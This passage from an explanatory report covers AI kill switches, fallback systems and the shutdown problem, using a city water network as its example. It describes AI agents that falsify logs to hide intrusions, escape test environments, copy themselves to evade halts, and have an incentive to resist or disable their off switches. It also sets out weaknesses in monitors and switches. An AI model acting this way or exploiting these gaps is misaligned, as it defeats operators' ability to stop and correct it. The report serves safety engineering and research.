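Monitors can also switch too often. Each worst-case assumption makes the limits stricter, and an overcautious monitor may block the AI every evening. Operators may then widen the limits without redoing the calculation.

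Switching after the plant has left the recoverable region may stop further harm, but it cannot guarantee recovery. Perez imagines an AI agent that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants to its own computers. After the agent is halted, the plants take several days to regain capacity, and the population has no other source of water in the meantime.

The architecture works best for systems such as water networks, where engineers can predict a tank's level with a simple equation and an older controller can do the whole job. A driverless car is harder because its simplest safe action is to pull over, and finding a safe place to stop takes much of the same perception software that may have failed. For a language model that reviews maintenance requests on a power grid, nobody has an equation that separates recoverable from unrecoverable advice. A monitor could still check for narrow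 errors, such as approving two outages on lines that must not be down together, but people would have to take over most of the model's work.

### People as the fallback

In August 2023, Britain's air traffic system had a human fallback that was too small to replace the software. Staff could type in about 60 flight plans an hour, while the software handled 700 to 800 at a typical busy time. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, the main control centre had seven terminals for this work, because staff normally used them only to correct the few plans that the software rejected. A second centre also had terminals, but nobody there was trained to enter full plans.

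The system also held four hours of processed data, which gave staff some time. But the data went out of date as aircraft changed speed or route, and NATS estimated that staff could keep up with the changes for only about two hours. Traffic flow regulators therefore cut the number of flights. The limit for British airspace fell from 360 flights an hour at 11:00 to 30 by 13:00. NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

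A fallback has to last until the repair is finished, including the time it takes to find someone who can make it. In this case, the fallback had to last so long partly because the right engineers were not on site. It was a public holiday, and the on-call engineer needed an hour and a half to get there for a restart that nobody could do remotely. Staff did not contact the manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure began, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found a solution within 30 minutes.

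NATS calculated that about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year in salaries, could provide 80 percent of the software's capacity during the busiest seven months, but it expected them to make more errors. The panel estimated that the incident cost £75 million to £100 million in total, or seven to nine years of those salaries. It agreed with NATS that a full manual replacement was not justified, and asked for a review of cheaper options.

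A handover takes time even with enough people present, and longer if they are out of practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation tends to leave people with the hardest situations while taking away the routine work that kept them in practice. Perez describes a 2014 release of toxic gas at a DuPont factory in Texas. Alarms warned of high pressure, but the operators attributed it to a familiar problem with condensed liquid in the pipes, and four workers died.

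People also fail to act even when they know the rules. According to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, pilots abandon only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, though the rules require them to abandon all of them. A plan that relies on an operator to halt the AI should therefore also have an automatic trigger.

The city can work out its staffing in the same way. Suppose running a district by hand takes ten minutes of an operator's time in every half hour. One operator can then manage three districts, so the city's ten districts need four operators. If only two work at night, they can cover six districts. They should take the ones with the smallest tanks, and the pumps in the other four should run at a fixed speed that engineers chose in advance.

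The city should also decide what level of service the fallback has to provide. Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should have to maintain a defined minimum rather than normal service during an interruption. For the city, this might mean maintaining drinking water, hydrant pressure and a full supply to hospitals, while suspending supply to parks and car washes.

Drills keep operators in practice and test the plan. If each of the city's 12 operators runs one district by hand for one shift every three months, that makes 48 shifts a year, or about one a week. The AI can run in shadow mode in that district during the shift. Some drills should be unannounced, at night or on a public holiday, with only the people who would be on duty then. Staff should time each handover and use the slowest result as t in the tank calculation. If it takes two hours to get someone to the pumps, the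 hilly district cannot rely on a human fallback alone.

### A weaker model in reserve

Many users of general-purpose AI have neither an old controller nor enough staff to take over. One proposal is for regulators to require AI providers to keep a weaker but more trusted model ready. If the main model turns out to be dangerous, the provider would send customers' requests to the reserve model until engineers fix the problem. The provider and customer would agree on the details and test the switch beforehand, because instructions written for one model may not work well with another.

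When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests on certain sensitive subjects to a weaker model, according to Perez. A few days later, after an order from the American government, the company withdrew Fable 5 and a related model from all customers, and worldwide access returned only on 1 July. A customer may therefore need a fallback even when the model is working normally. Perez also describes a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 that would have officials consider requiring a switch to "a backup system or an earlier version" when an AI service stops.

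However, the reserve model may share the main model's fault. Two models from one company may have learned from much of the same data and run on the same servers. Thapa and colleagues warn that shared models and suppliers can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure. The British backup system is an example of such a shared failure, although two generations of an AI model differ more than two copies of one program.

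Whether a reserve model is safer depends on why the provider halted the main model. If a recent update caused the fault, an earlier version probably doesn't have it. If the main model is dangerous because it is unusually good at breaking into computers, a weaker model is safer even if it has many ordinary faults. But if somebody tampered with training data that both models used, the reserve may be just as compromised.

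Capacity is another problem. A provider with enough servers for a small test may not have enough when thousands of customers switch at the same moment. Providers would have to pay for spare servers or decide in advance which customers come first, presumably putting hospitals and utilities ahead of students who want help with an essay.

A weaker model therefore makes most sense for work that no simpler system can do, such as reading the California grid's outage requests, which would otherwise take analysts many hours. The city's pumps already have a rule-based controller that shares no code or training data with the AI. A reserve model might save more electricity than this controller during a long halt, but the city would have to put the model through the same staged activation as the AI and still keep the rule-based controller ready as a backup.

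## How is a kill switch built, and where does it act?

A kill switch takes control of the city's pumps away from the AI, which has to happen before a fallback controller can run them. It is a mechanism outside the AI's normal operation that halts the AI, on command or automatically. Most kill switches are procedures or software rather than physical buttons. According to the German broadcaster DW, the "switch" in an American bill on the subject would be a company disabling or throttling a number of technical processes. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* adds that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging a single machine would not shut them down.

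### Where a halt can act

A chain of equipment connects an AI's calculations to their effects, and people can break the chain at several points. The times in this table are rough estimates, measured from when someone decides to halt the AI.

| Where the halt acts | Time to take effect | What it stops | Side effects | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single command | Under a second | That command | Later commands may assume that it went through | The plant's operator |
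| Credentials and tools | Seconds to an hour | New actions through those accounts | Other programs on the same accounts stop too | The plant's operator or a cloud provider |
| The running model | Seconds to minutes | One copy, or every copy its host runs | Other users of a shared copy lose it | Whoever hosts the model |
| The machine | Seconds | Every program on it | Evidence in its memory disappears | The machine's owner |
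| The data centre | Minutes to hours | Every machine in the building | Unrelated customers lose service | The data centre's operator |
| The network | Under a second for one cable, perhaps days for every route into a site | Communication, though the AI can go on computing | Staff lose remote monitoring and repair | The plant's operator on site, telecom companies outside |
| The electricity supply | Hours or days if the site has generators | Everything on that supply | Neighbours may lose power too | The utility or grid operator |

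The limiter in the city's staged trial acts on single commands. It is fast and disturbs almost nothing, but it blocks only commands that someone thought to prohibit.

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let a program use other systems. Axios describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that blocks an AI agent's credentials and can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. This works best if each agent has its own identity, which a security executive recommends in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. If the city's AI logs in with an engineer's account, revoking the account also locks out the engineer. Revocation can also be delayed, because many services check only that a digital pass is genuine and unexpired, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. A one-hour pass may therefore keep working until it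 expires.

Stopping the program or the machine can fail because cloud systems often restart a crashed program automatically on another machine. Unless engineers turn this feature off, it will also restart an AI that they halted on purpose.

The city has an unusually good place for its switch, because all the AI's commands to the pumps pass through one connection into the control network. Opening a relay (an electrically operated switch) on that connection takes effect in under a second, leaves the old controller running the pumps, and needs no help from an outside company. An AI agent with email, cloud accounts and access to hundreds of organisations has no single connection that can be cut. Halting it may mean working down through several of the methods in the table, and the lower ones do more collateral damage and depend on people further from the plant.

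### The Brown University ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), arranges such measures as a ladder of six rungs. The ladder is meant for an AI in the United States that has escaped its operator's control.

1. The developer, or the company using the AI, detects the problem. This fails if the AI conceals its activity or nobody is watching carefully enough.
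2. The developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the AI from the network and revokes its credentials. The AI may hold others that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may already be running on computers that the developer does not control.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time.
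5. The authorities compel network companies to cut the facility off. They have to reach many private companies, and a single missed connection is a problem.
6. The utility, grid operator or government cuts the electricity. Backup power may keep the facility running, or the AI may use computers abroad.

Six rungs may give a false sense of security because their failures may not be independent. If each of the first five failed independently one time in ten, all five would fail together only once in 100,000 cases. But Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could cause several of the failures, by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or by feeding them false monitoring data. In their illustration, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including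 hospitals and utilities, and falsifies its logs so that the firm sees nothing unusual. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent, so the third rung is missing from the start.

The paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut a data centre's power, and that the grid is at best a weak backstop. Officials would first have to find the data centre. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are many, small and hard to spot. Officials would also face legal and institutional uncertainty, and would realistically have to go through the courts to force a shutdown. Even then, the data centre might keep running on backup power, as data centres did in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

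If a data centre's operator cooperates, the utility doesn't need to cut the power, because the operator can shut the building down from inside. If the operator refuses, backup generators will keep the building running until their fuel runs out. Cutting the power is more promising against large facilities that cannot move. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* suggests that energy controls matter most where dangerous AI depends on big, visible, concentrated infrastructure, such as the sites that train the largest models.

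The city's AI runs in the water company's own server room, so the building is easy to find. But the AI and the pump controls may be on the same circuit, in which case cutting power to the AI could also cut power to the pump controls.

### What a good switch needs

A switch should share as little as possible with the AI it halts. If a halt order travels over the AI's network, a malfunction that floods the network with messages can block the order. If the switch and the AI run on one computer, a crash can disable both, and an AI with access to the computer's files could disable the switch. The city's relay should need a steady current to stay closed, so that a power failure opens it and disconnects the AI. The switch also needs its own source of information, because a monitor that reads only the AI's logs will miss anything that isn't recorded in them.

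NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, applied this principle in a product called Sentry in September 2026. According to Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, Sentry runs on a different processor from the AI agent and can quarantine it within milliseconds if it tries to cross a boundary. The speed is NVIDIA's own figure, and Sentry enforces only boundaries that someone has defined in advance. An NVIDIA executive said the new platform could have prevented a break-in that July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Exame's *Nvidia cria plataforma para impedir 'fuga' de agentes de IA* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has agreed to buy Hugging Face, so NVIDIA has a direct interest in the story.

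The switch must also check that an order is authentic. Otherwise, anyone who can imitate the control room can cut off the AI, perhaps when the fallback is weakest. A digital signature proves who sent an order, and a serial number lets the switch reject a real order that an attacker has recorded and sent again. These checks should not slow an emergency halt. A button inside a locked control room needs no password, because the lock already limits who can reach it.

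Partial halts make people more willing to act. An operator who sees odd behaviour in one district may wait for more evidence if the only option is to halt the AI in all ten, but has little reason to wait if that district can be cut off alone. The full halt is still necessary for faults that nobody can locate.

For every kind of halt, staff should know in advance what the plant will do, in terms they can check on the instruments. "All ten districts follow the old controller within 30 seconds, and no tank is outside its limits" is a better description of the end state than "The AI is off."

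Regular testing is necessary because a broken switch looks the same as a working one until somebody uses it. Suppose hidden faults disable the switch at an average rate of λ per year, and staff test it every T years and repair what they find. If faults are rare, a fault has on average existed for half the interval when a test finds it, so

probability that the switch is broken at a random moment ≈ λT/2.

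If the switch develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, a yearly test leaves a 5 percent chance that it will not work when the city needs it. A monthly test reduces this to about 0.4 percent.

### Permission that expires

An ordinary kill switch fails if the halt order cannot get through. A dead-man switch instead lets the AI act only while it receives a repeated permission signal, which engineers call a heartbeat. Dead-man switches are named after train controls that apply the brakes when the driver lets go.

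Suppose the control room renews the AI's permission every ten seconds, and each renewal is valid for L minutes. If the control room stops sending renewals or loses its connection, the relay opens within L minutes and the old controller takes over.

Choosing L is a compromise. A short period halts a dangerous AI quickly, but minor network trouble will halt a healthy one. If the link has N outages a year and their lengths follow the common exponential pattern with an average of m minutes, then

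accidental halts per year ≈ N × e^(−L/m).

With ten outages a year that average three minutes each, a one-minute permission causes about seven accidental halts a year. A five-minute permission causes about two a year, and a fifteen-minute permission causes about one every 15 years. The city can still halt the system without waiting 15 minutes by sending an explicit halt order, so the expiry matters only if that order fails to arrive.

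An accidental loss of signal should only reduce efficiency, because the city's pumps keep running. The exception is a storm that cuts the link to all ten districts at once, which is another reason to calculate the tank limits for a halt of the whole network.

A heartbeat that a small program sends every ten seconds, whatever happens, shows only that the program is running. The city should send a heartbeat only after a monitor has confirmed that the sensors agree with one another and that an operator has responded to a prompt within, say, the past hour.

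Expiring permission is useful for office software as well. A researcher quoted by IT Brew recommends credentials that expire after a set time, so that agents do not "operate in perpetuity". OpenAI has a similar default, according to Axios. When an AI monitor raises an alarm about an agent, the staff on duty must pause the agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

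An alarm-based rule like this one still depends on the monitor detecting a problem. In a test that Axios also reports, Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each against automated monitoring, which caught 8 of the attacks every time and never caught 20 others.

### Off-switches inside chips

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building a dead-man switch into AI chips. The chips would need regular permission to run, and a regulator could shut them down by no longer granting it. This would work even on stolen chips in an unknown building with no internet connection, where a regulator could not reliably send an "off" signal.

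Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls something simple but essential, such as whether data goes left or right, and keeps a count of how many operations it may still perform. The count starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block then generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorises use. The authoriser returns a licence for that number, signed with a secret key. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its count, then subtracts one for every operation. When the count reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

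The random number prevents anyone from using a licence twice. Take Petrie's example of a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years. That makes about 3.65 trillion licences. There are 2¹²⁸ possible numbers, so the chance that a new one matches an old licence is about one in 10²⁶. (Petrie's figure is ten times higher, apparently through a slip in the multiplication, but this makes no practical difference.)

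At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of the blocks would take up only about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in NVIDIA's H100 chip. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the functions they control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares Petrie's design with one that puts enforcement in a single extra processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which gives the attacker one target instead of thousands.

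Petrie's chips do not exist yet. In their survey *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated data-centre controls as technically ready but gave controls built into hardware their lowest rating. Petrie expects that new chips would take years to design and longer to replace the old ones. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) had proposed a version for existing chips that uses firmware, the basic software built into a device. He thought it might be possible within a year, though it would be easier to defeat with physical tampering.

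Even a perfect chip switch would be a poor emergency stop for a water network. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't stop legitimate users. A dangerous AI could therefore run for days after the authoriser decides to halt it. Because the count falls with each operation and not with time, a chip working at a tenth of its normal speed could make a one-day licence last ten days.

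A power cut causes the opposite problem. The count resets to zero, so every chip needs a new licence before it can work again, and a storm that cuts the power may also cut the network. Petrie proposes sending licences by satellite or carrying them in on a storage device, which an operator would have to arrange beforehand. The switch doesn't affect the small models that dose chemicals in Korea, because they can run on ordinary computers. It is much better suited to the purpose Petrie designed it for, which is to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more AI chips.

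### Cloudflare and Triton

On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for many websites, caused an outage by using a kill switch. Cloudflare (2025) published an account the same day.

Cloudflare's engineers were gradually introducing a larger memory buffer to protect customers against a newly discovered vulnerability. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger buffer. They didn't need the tool at the time, so they turned it off with a kill switch meant for misbehaving rules. The switch works through a system that changes every server within seconds rather than in stages. Cloudflare had used it several times before, and the engineers followed the written procedure, but nobody had ever applied the switch to an "execute" rule, which runs a further set of rules.

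The switch did skip the rule, but another piece of code then tried to read the rule's results, found none and failed. That faulty code had been there for years. For about 25 minutes, Cloudflare returned errors to visitors of the affected websites, which account for about 28 percent of its web traffic.

*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the company as harmed by a system designed to improve reliability. Engineers usually test a kill switch by checking that its target stops. For each kind of target, they also have to test whether everything that relied on it can work without it. Cloudflare was turning off a tool, which wasn't urgent, so it could also have avoided most of the damage by starting with a few servers. A kill switch has to be able to skip the stages in an emergency, but staff don't need to skip them for routine work. Cloudflare (2025) later adopted the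 motto "Fail Small" in its plan to prevent such outages.

In 2017, attackers installed malicious software, known as Triton, in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were separate from the ordinary control system and served only to shut the plant down if it became dangerous. But engineers programmed them from a workstation, which the attackers reached through the network. A physical key on the controllers can block reprogramming, but it had been left in the position that allows it.

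An attacker who takes over a safety controller can shut down a healthy plant or, much worse, stop the controller from acting during a real emergency. The shutdown that exposed Triton happened after an internal check failed, apparently because the attackers made a mistake. Without that mistake, the plant might have kept running for months with safety controllers that an outsider could switch off. The city's relay would have the same weakness if engineers could reprogram it over the office network.

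### The switch as a target

NVIDIA made the general case against remote switches in August 2025, shortly after a Chinese regulator summoned it over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. It says the company's chips are in medical scanners, air traffic radar and city traffic systems, which a stolen switch might disable. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

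Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a proposed American law, replied that they did not want the kill switches NVIDIA was attacking. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that the bill rules out any requirement for a kill switch. The bill would make companies verify where chips are, for example by timing a signal, which locates a chip to within about 50 miles. Supporters are therefore defending location checks while conceding NVIDIA's point about kill switches.

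Petrie's design answers part of the objection better. The chip holds only a public key, so taking it apart reveals no secret. The buyer would also know the mechanism is there, which isn't true of a hidden backdoor. But the authoriser now has a secret key to protect. A thief who steals it can defeat the switch by issuing unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroys every copy can permanently disable all the chips that depend on it. Petrie recommends distributed backups, different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to use a key.

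If the last measure requires any three of five parties to sign each licence, a thief has to steal three keys to keep a forbidden system running. Halting a system also takes three parties, because the licence lapses only if three withhold their signatures. One missing or corrupted party therefore cannot do either. The drawback is that a party who sees a danger before the others cannot stop the chips alone.

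NVIDIA's objection is strongest against a single remote switch for millions of chips in many industries. It is much weaker against the city's relay, which affects one AI, has no internet connection, and leaves the water running when it opens. NVIDIA's own Sentry is closer to the relay because it serves the company that runs the agent. Builders can limit the damage from a switch's misuse by limiting how much it can halt and by making sure a fallback takes over no matter who triggers the switch.

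### Shutdown drills

Drills test both whether a switch works and whether people can use it. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants limits on advanced AI, proposes in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* to shut down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that do not comply. It compares these drills to the hourly tests of the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

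A ten-minute shutdown drill once a year would take up about 0.002 percent of the year, so the direct disruption looks tiny. The drill would show whether orders reach every company and whether each can carry them out. It could also expose forgotten dependencies, such as a hospital's booking system that stops working without a language model.

However, five minutes is too short to test most fallbacks. The British air traffic system had hours of stored data and would have passed such a drill easily. Restarting could also take much longer than the drill. Halting everything at once on the first attempt would be reckless, because several organisations might share one small fallback, and the drill could then cause the kind of emergency it was meant to prepare for.

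A better programme would expand in stages, as activation does, starting with a short halt of one service and moving to longer halts of more services. The city could begin with one district for an hour and eventually halt the AI everywhere for a full day, including an evening peak. It should test each way of triggering a halt separately: the button, the remote order and the expiry of the heartbeat. If staff always use the button, they won't find out if the heartbeat has stopped working.

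### What a halt leaves behind

Some of the AI's effects continue after a successful halt. A valve commanded to close over ten minutes will keep closing. If the AI sends every pump a 24-hour schedule at midnight and is halted at noon, the pumps will follow that schedule for another 12 hours unless somebody clears it. The halt procedure therefore has to cover stored commands as well as new ones.

Physical processes cannot be cancelled in this way. Suppose the AI overdoses the water with chlorine for 20 minutes before an operator halts it. If water moves through the main at half a metre per second, 600 metres of it is overdosed. If the first houses are nine kilometres away, the overdosed water reaches them after five hours. The halt stops more water from being overdosed, but staff still have to flush the pipe or warn residents before it arrives.

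An agent with wider access can leave more behind, such as new accounts, changed files and messages that people have already acted on. Credentials it created may let another program continue its work. Staff can reverse these effects only if they know about them, so the event recorder needs to cover every system the agent could reach, and the agent must not be able to access the recorder.

Copies of an AI are harder still to stop because, as *Dead switches as AI safety tools* notes, a dead-man switch works only on machines that have one. Barnett and colleagues think it would be fairly straightforward to shut down an AI confined to data centres, but they are unsure whether this is technically feasible once it has spread across personal computers. The options they list for further research include turning off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics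 over a wide area. Either could do more damage to a city's water supply than most faults in the AI that runs it. Colgan and colleagues also accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on an agent that can move to new computers faster than people can find it.

A halt can come too late, so the systems that an AI might damage need their own protection. Barnett and colleagues recommend fail-safe mechanisms in stock markets, power grids and supply chains to keep one failure from setting off others. In the city's network, simple devices can do the same job, such as an overflow pipe on each tank and a chlorine alarm downstream of the treatment works with its own sensor and battery.

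## Would the AI have a reason to prevent its own shutdown?

A kill switch can fail because a relay sticks or an order gets lost. It could also fail because the AI's own actions interfere with it, even if the AI has no survival instinct. In research on this problem, an agent is a program that picks the actions it predicts will earn the highest score, and its goal is whatever the score measures. Saying that an agent "prefers" to stay on means only that staying on scores higher.

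### Why staying on usually scores higher

Suppose the city's AI earns a point for every dollar of electricity it saves compared with the old controller, and earns nothing during a halt. If an action makes a halt less likely, and loses fewer points than it is expected to save, the AI scores higher on average by taking it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of this reasoning: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning would apply if the AI were scored on keeping pressure steady, as long as it did so better than the old controller.

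Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains with a simple example. An agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Each room leads to further choices, but shutdown doesn't. If the rooms lead to nine possible final outcomes, and the agent's favourite is picked at random from those nine and shutdown, shutdown will be the favourite only one time in ten.

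Nobody picks a real AI's goals at random, though. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an AI may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on may help with one goal and conflict with the rest, so the argument that an AI would resist shutdown depends on an assumption about how much each goal counts. He also rejects the idea that training leaves behaviour in new situations unconstrained. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one, and it may likewise learn to honour stop requests in general.

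Thorstad mainly considers whether an AI would resist shutdown when its actions threaten humanity's survival. He argues that such a catastrophe would ruin most goals, so an AI would often have its own reason to stop. This is less reassuring for a water company, whose AI could cause smaller harms, such as weak pressure in top-floor flats. An AI rewarded only for saving electricity would lose no reward when that happens, so it would not have that reason to stop.

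The argument also requires an AI that looks far enough ahead to account for a halt and can affect whether it happens. K-water's random forests, which learn from past plant data, probably meet neither condition. A reinforcement-learning controller might meet both, and a language-model agent with access to the company's servers and email has many more ways to affect a halt.

### The off-switch game

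*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when an agent would do better by leaving its off switch alone. In the paper's model, the agent tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off.

Imagine that the city's AI has a new pumping plan. By its own estimate, the plan is worth +10 to the city with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. The average results are

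acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

switching off: 0

deferring to an operator who always judges correctly: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Deferring is best because the operator blocks the plan only when it is bad. The operator's decision gives the AI information that it lacks.

Now let the operator make the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. A good plan then goes ahead with probability 1 − e, and a bad one with probability e:

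deferring = 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e.

Waiting for the operator and acting at once have equal value when 7 − 13e = 1, or e = 6/13, about 46 percent. So waiting is worthwhile even if the operator is only slightly better than a coin toss. But the result depends heavily on how sure the AI is that the plan is good.

| Probability that the plan is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring no longer pays |
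|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An AI that is 99 percent sure its action is right does better by bypassing an operator who is wrong more than about one time in fifty. An AI that is completely sure has no reason to defer to an operator who ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the second result in general, and they accept that deferring is sometimes wrong. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

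The calculation uses the AI's own estimates of the plan and the operator, so the danger is an AI that is confident but wrong. If the AI wrongly treats saving electricity as all that matters, an operator who protects the hilltop by repeatedly rejecting low-electricity plans will look to it like a poor judge, and it will have the least reason to defer when the operator is correcting its mistake.

Making the AI less certain gives it more reason to defer, but also makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that adding more uncertainty loses more value when the agent has more actions to choose from. Their game also assigns no penalty to waiting for a human decision. But an AI that proposed a plan every five minutes would ask its operator for 288 decisions a day, and the operator would make more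 mistakes as they tired.

Later work made the model more general. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) identifies a problem in how developers collect people's preferences. Developers usually make a person choose between two answers, even if the person cannot rank them. The person may then choose differently the next time and so look less reliable than they are.

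Another limitation of the original model, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about the goal. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn more about the goal, and then decide for itself.

### What interruptions teach a learning system

An AI that learns on the job can come to avoid interruptions even if it has no model of the off switch. If operators take over whenever a certain pressure gauge reads low, the AI may learn to keep that reading high while pressure falls in the next street. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a notice from the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on learners that neither avoid interruptions nor seek them. They showed that some standard algorithms already have this property and others need only a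 small change.

Q-learning and Sarsa, two such algorithms, both estimate how good each action is in each situation and correct the estimate after every step. Leaving out some details, they move it towards these values:

Q-learning: reward now + value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward now + value of the next action actually taken.

Suppose a pumping plan earns 2 points now and leads to a situation in which the AI's best action is worth 10. Half the time, operators step in then and do something worth 0 by the AI's score. Q-learning ignores the operators' action and values the plan at 2 + 10 = 12. Sarsa includes it and values the plan at 2 + 5 = 7 on average. If another plan is worth 9 and never leads operators to step in, Sarsa will switch to it and Q-learning will not. If the operators' actions had scored higher than the AI's own, Sarsa would have learned to seek interruptions.

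Orseau and Armstrong's modified version of Sarsa removes this bias. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) states that policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, are not safely interruptible, though a simple change sometimes fixes this. The paper notes that the solution relies on interruptions that replace the agent's action instead of freezing the agent in place. Q-learning also has to keep trying a wide enough range of actions, and *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds that operators cannot interrupt all the time, because the agent would then never learn what its own actions would have achieved.

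Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from distorting what the AI learns, but it gives the AI no reason to protect its off switch. An AI indifferent to interruptions might still disable the switch if doing so saved a little electricity.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this combination is difficult. Informally:

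1. An agent that prefers the outcome with the button unpressed will try to prevent the pressing. One that prefers the outcome with the button pressed will try to cause it.
2. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. The more patient an agent is, the more it will pay to influence the button.

The second theorem applies to the city because an AI that can rank thousands of pumping schedules will seldom rate "halted tonight" and "running tonight" as exactly equal. The more patient the AI is, the more it would give up to prevent a shutdown. Suppose it earns 100 points a day while it runs. If it values each day at half the day before, all its future points are worth 200 today, and it would give up at most that many to prevent a permanent shutdown. If it values each day at 99 percent of the day before, they are worth 10,000.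 The city cannot simply remove this patience, because the controller needs it to plan for a dry summer.

The theorems rest on conditions that look harmless, such as consistent preferences. Thorstad disputes the condition that the agent cares only about the consequences of influencing the shutdown button, not about the act itself. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop can change what an agent prefers, both because it suggests that something is wrong and because the agent may count defying a person as bad in itself. This is a fair objection to treating the theorems as a prediction about every AI. But an engineer who relies on it has to show that their particular AI gives such requests enough weight.

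Another response is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Cullen and colleagues did this in small simulated worlds where agents collect coins. Thorstad objects that such an agent picks its run length at random, even when a longer run would let it collect far more, so there is no upper limit on how much performance it can lose.

### Shutdown above every other objective

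Benavoli and colleagues propose that obeying a shutdown instruction should outrank everything else. A large but finite bonus for obeying would not guarantee this. If obeying is worth 1,000 points and each completed task is worth 10, an AI that could complete 101 more tasks by disobeying would score higher if it disobeyed. With an infinite bonus, the AI could not tell which of two pumping plans was better, because plans worth 5 and 7 points would both total infinity once it added the bonus.

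Their solution is to keep two separate scores, one for complying with the shutdown instruction and one for the task. The AI compares its options on compliance first and uses the task score only to break ties. It can therefore still choose the better plan when it hasn't been told to stop, but once it has, no number of completed tasks justifies ignoring the instruction.

An AI may not learn this ranking from examples of people's choices. If the examples leave out whether anyone had asked for a shutdown, the AI will learn a general preference for or against shutdown, which is the situation in Thornley's first theorem. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building in the ranking, but they leave how to do so to future work. They also assume that the surroundings can cope when the AI stops, as a qualified pilot can when an autopilot switches off.

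Strict priority can also cause trouble when the AI is uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues observe that a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because any trip carries a small risk of killing someone. They consider a shutdown order much clearer. But if the top score measured the probability of complying with future orders, the city's AI might neglect the pumps to make tiny improvements to the link that carries those orders.

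### An AI whose main goal is to shut down

Conitzer proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second. The AI sits inside two barriers, with a shutdown button between them. The inner barrier is weak enough that any dangerous ability would get the AI through it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. A weak AI cannot reach the button, so it does its work. An AI that becomes too capable gets through the inner barrier and shuts itself down.

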